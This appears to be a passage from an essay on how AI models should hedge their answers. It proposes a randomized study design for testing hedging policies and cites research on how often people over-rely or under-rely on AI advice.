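AI developers already tell their models to hedge. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a 2024 description of how its models should behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also told its models to hedge in everyday language and give percentages only when asked. In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence.

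Whether a model should hedge or abstain depends on how much each outcome is worth, not just on how the outcomes rank. Suppose a hedged right answer is worth 0.8 points, no answer 0 and a hedged wrong answer −0.5. The model should offer a hedged answer whenever its confidence is above about 38%. If a hedged wrong answer is worth −2 instead, the threshold rises to about 71%, although the ranking is the same.

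### A test protocol

A developer could test a hedging policy by randomly assigning people to groups. One group would work without the AI, a second would see its answers without hedges, and a third would see the answers with the model's own hedges. A fourth would see the same number of hedges placed at random. Further groups could test other policies, such as giving a reason and a way to check the answer. Everyone would be free to search the web or ask a second chatbot that always sounds sure.

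| Element | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| A group without the AI | Praising a hedge that only makes a harmful adviser less harmful |
| A group that sees flat answers | Crediting the hedge with a benefit of the advice itself |
| A group that sees random hedges | Mistaking general caution for use of the information in the hedges |
| Ordinary questions, with the AI's usual accuracy | Favouring warnings by making the AI wrong unusually often |
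| The model's own hedges | Testing perfect warnings that no real model can give |
| Separate rates of overreliance and underreliance | Hiding a loss of right answers behind a fall in wrong ones |
| A confident rival that people may consult | Missing people who leave when the AI hedges |
| The score from always following the AI | Overlooking that people would have done better by copying it |

Existing studies often lack some of these elements. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven used a simulated AI and 20 recruited novices. A test of medical or legal advice should include both professionals and members of the public, because the two groups have such different things to fall back on.

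*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows why a test needs both reliance rates and the score from always following the AI. The study combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time if it was right. The 80% figure alone would make their judgement look better than it was.

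The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, so people who always followed it would have been right in about 62% of them. People were right in about 52%, as calculated from the rates of overreliance and underreliance. Reporting only the 20% overreliance rate would have made their decisions look better than they were.

Berger and colleagues also suggest another comparison for the test, in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. If it also beat hedged advice, an organisation that could afford the extra staff might do better to hide the AI's answer until people had given their own.

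The test should record when people consult the rival, whether they return to the AI and which source they finally follow. Some participants should use the AI for several weeks on their own questions, because a policy could help people on the day of the test but drive them away over time, which measuring accuracy alone would not reveal. Participants should also face decisions in which one mistake does more harm than another, as in the medication example, so that the test can measure the value of a warning that leaves the best guess unchanged.

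The test also has to be large. The groups in the first medical experiment each gave about 750 to 900 answers. With 750 answers per group and accuracy near 70%, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.6 percentage points, even if every answer is independent. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,700 answers per group. The earlier calculation suggested that hedges as weak as the ones models now offer unprompted add about one point, and detecting that gain would take about 33,000 answers per group.
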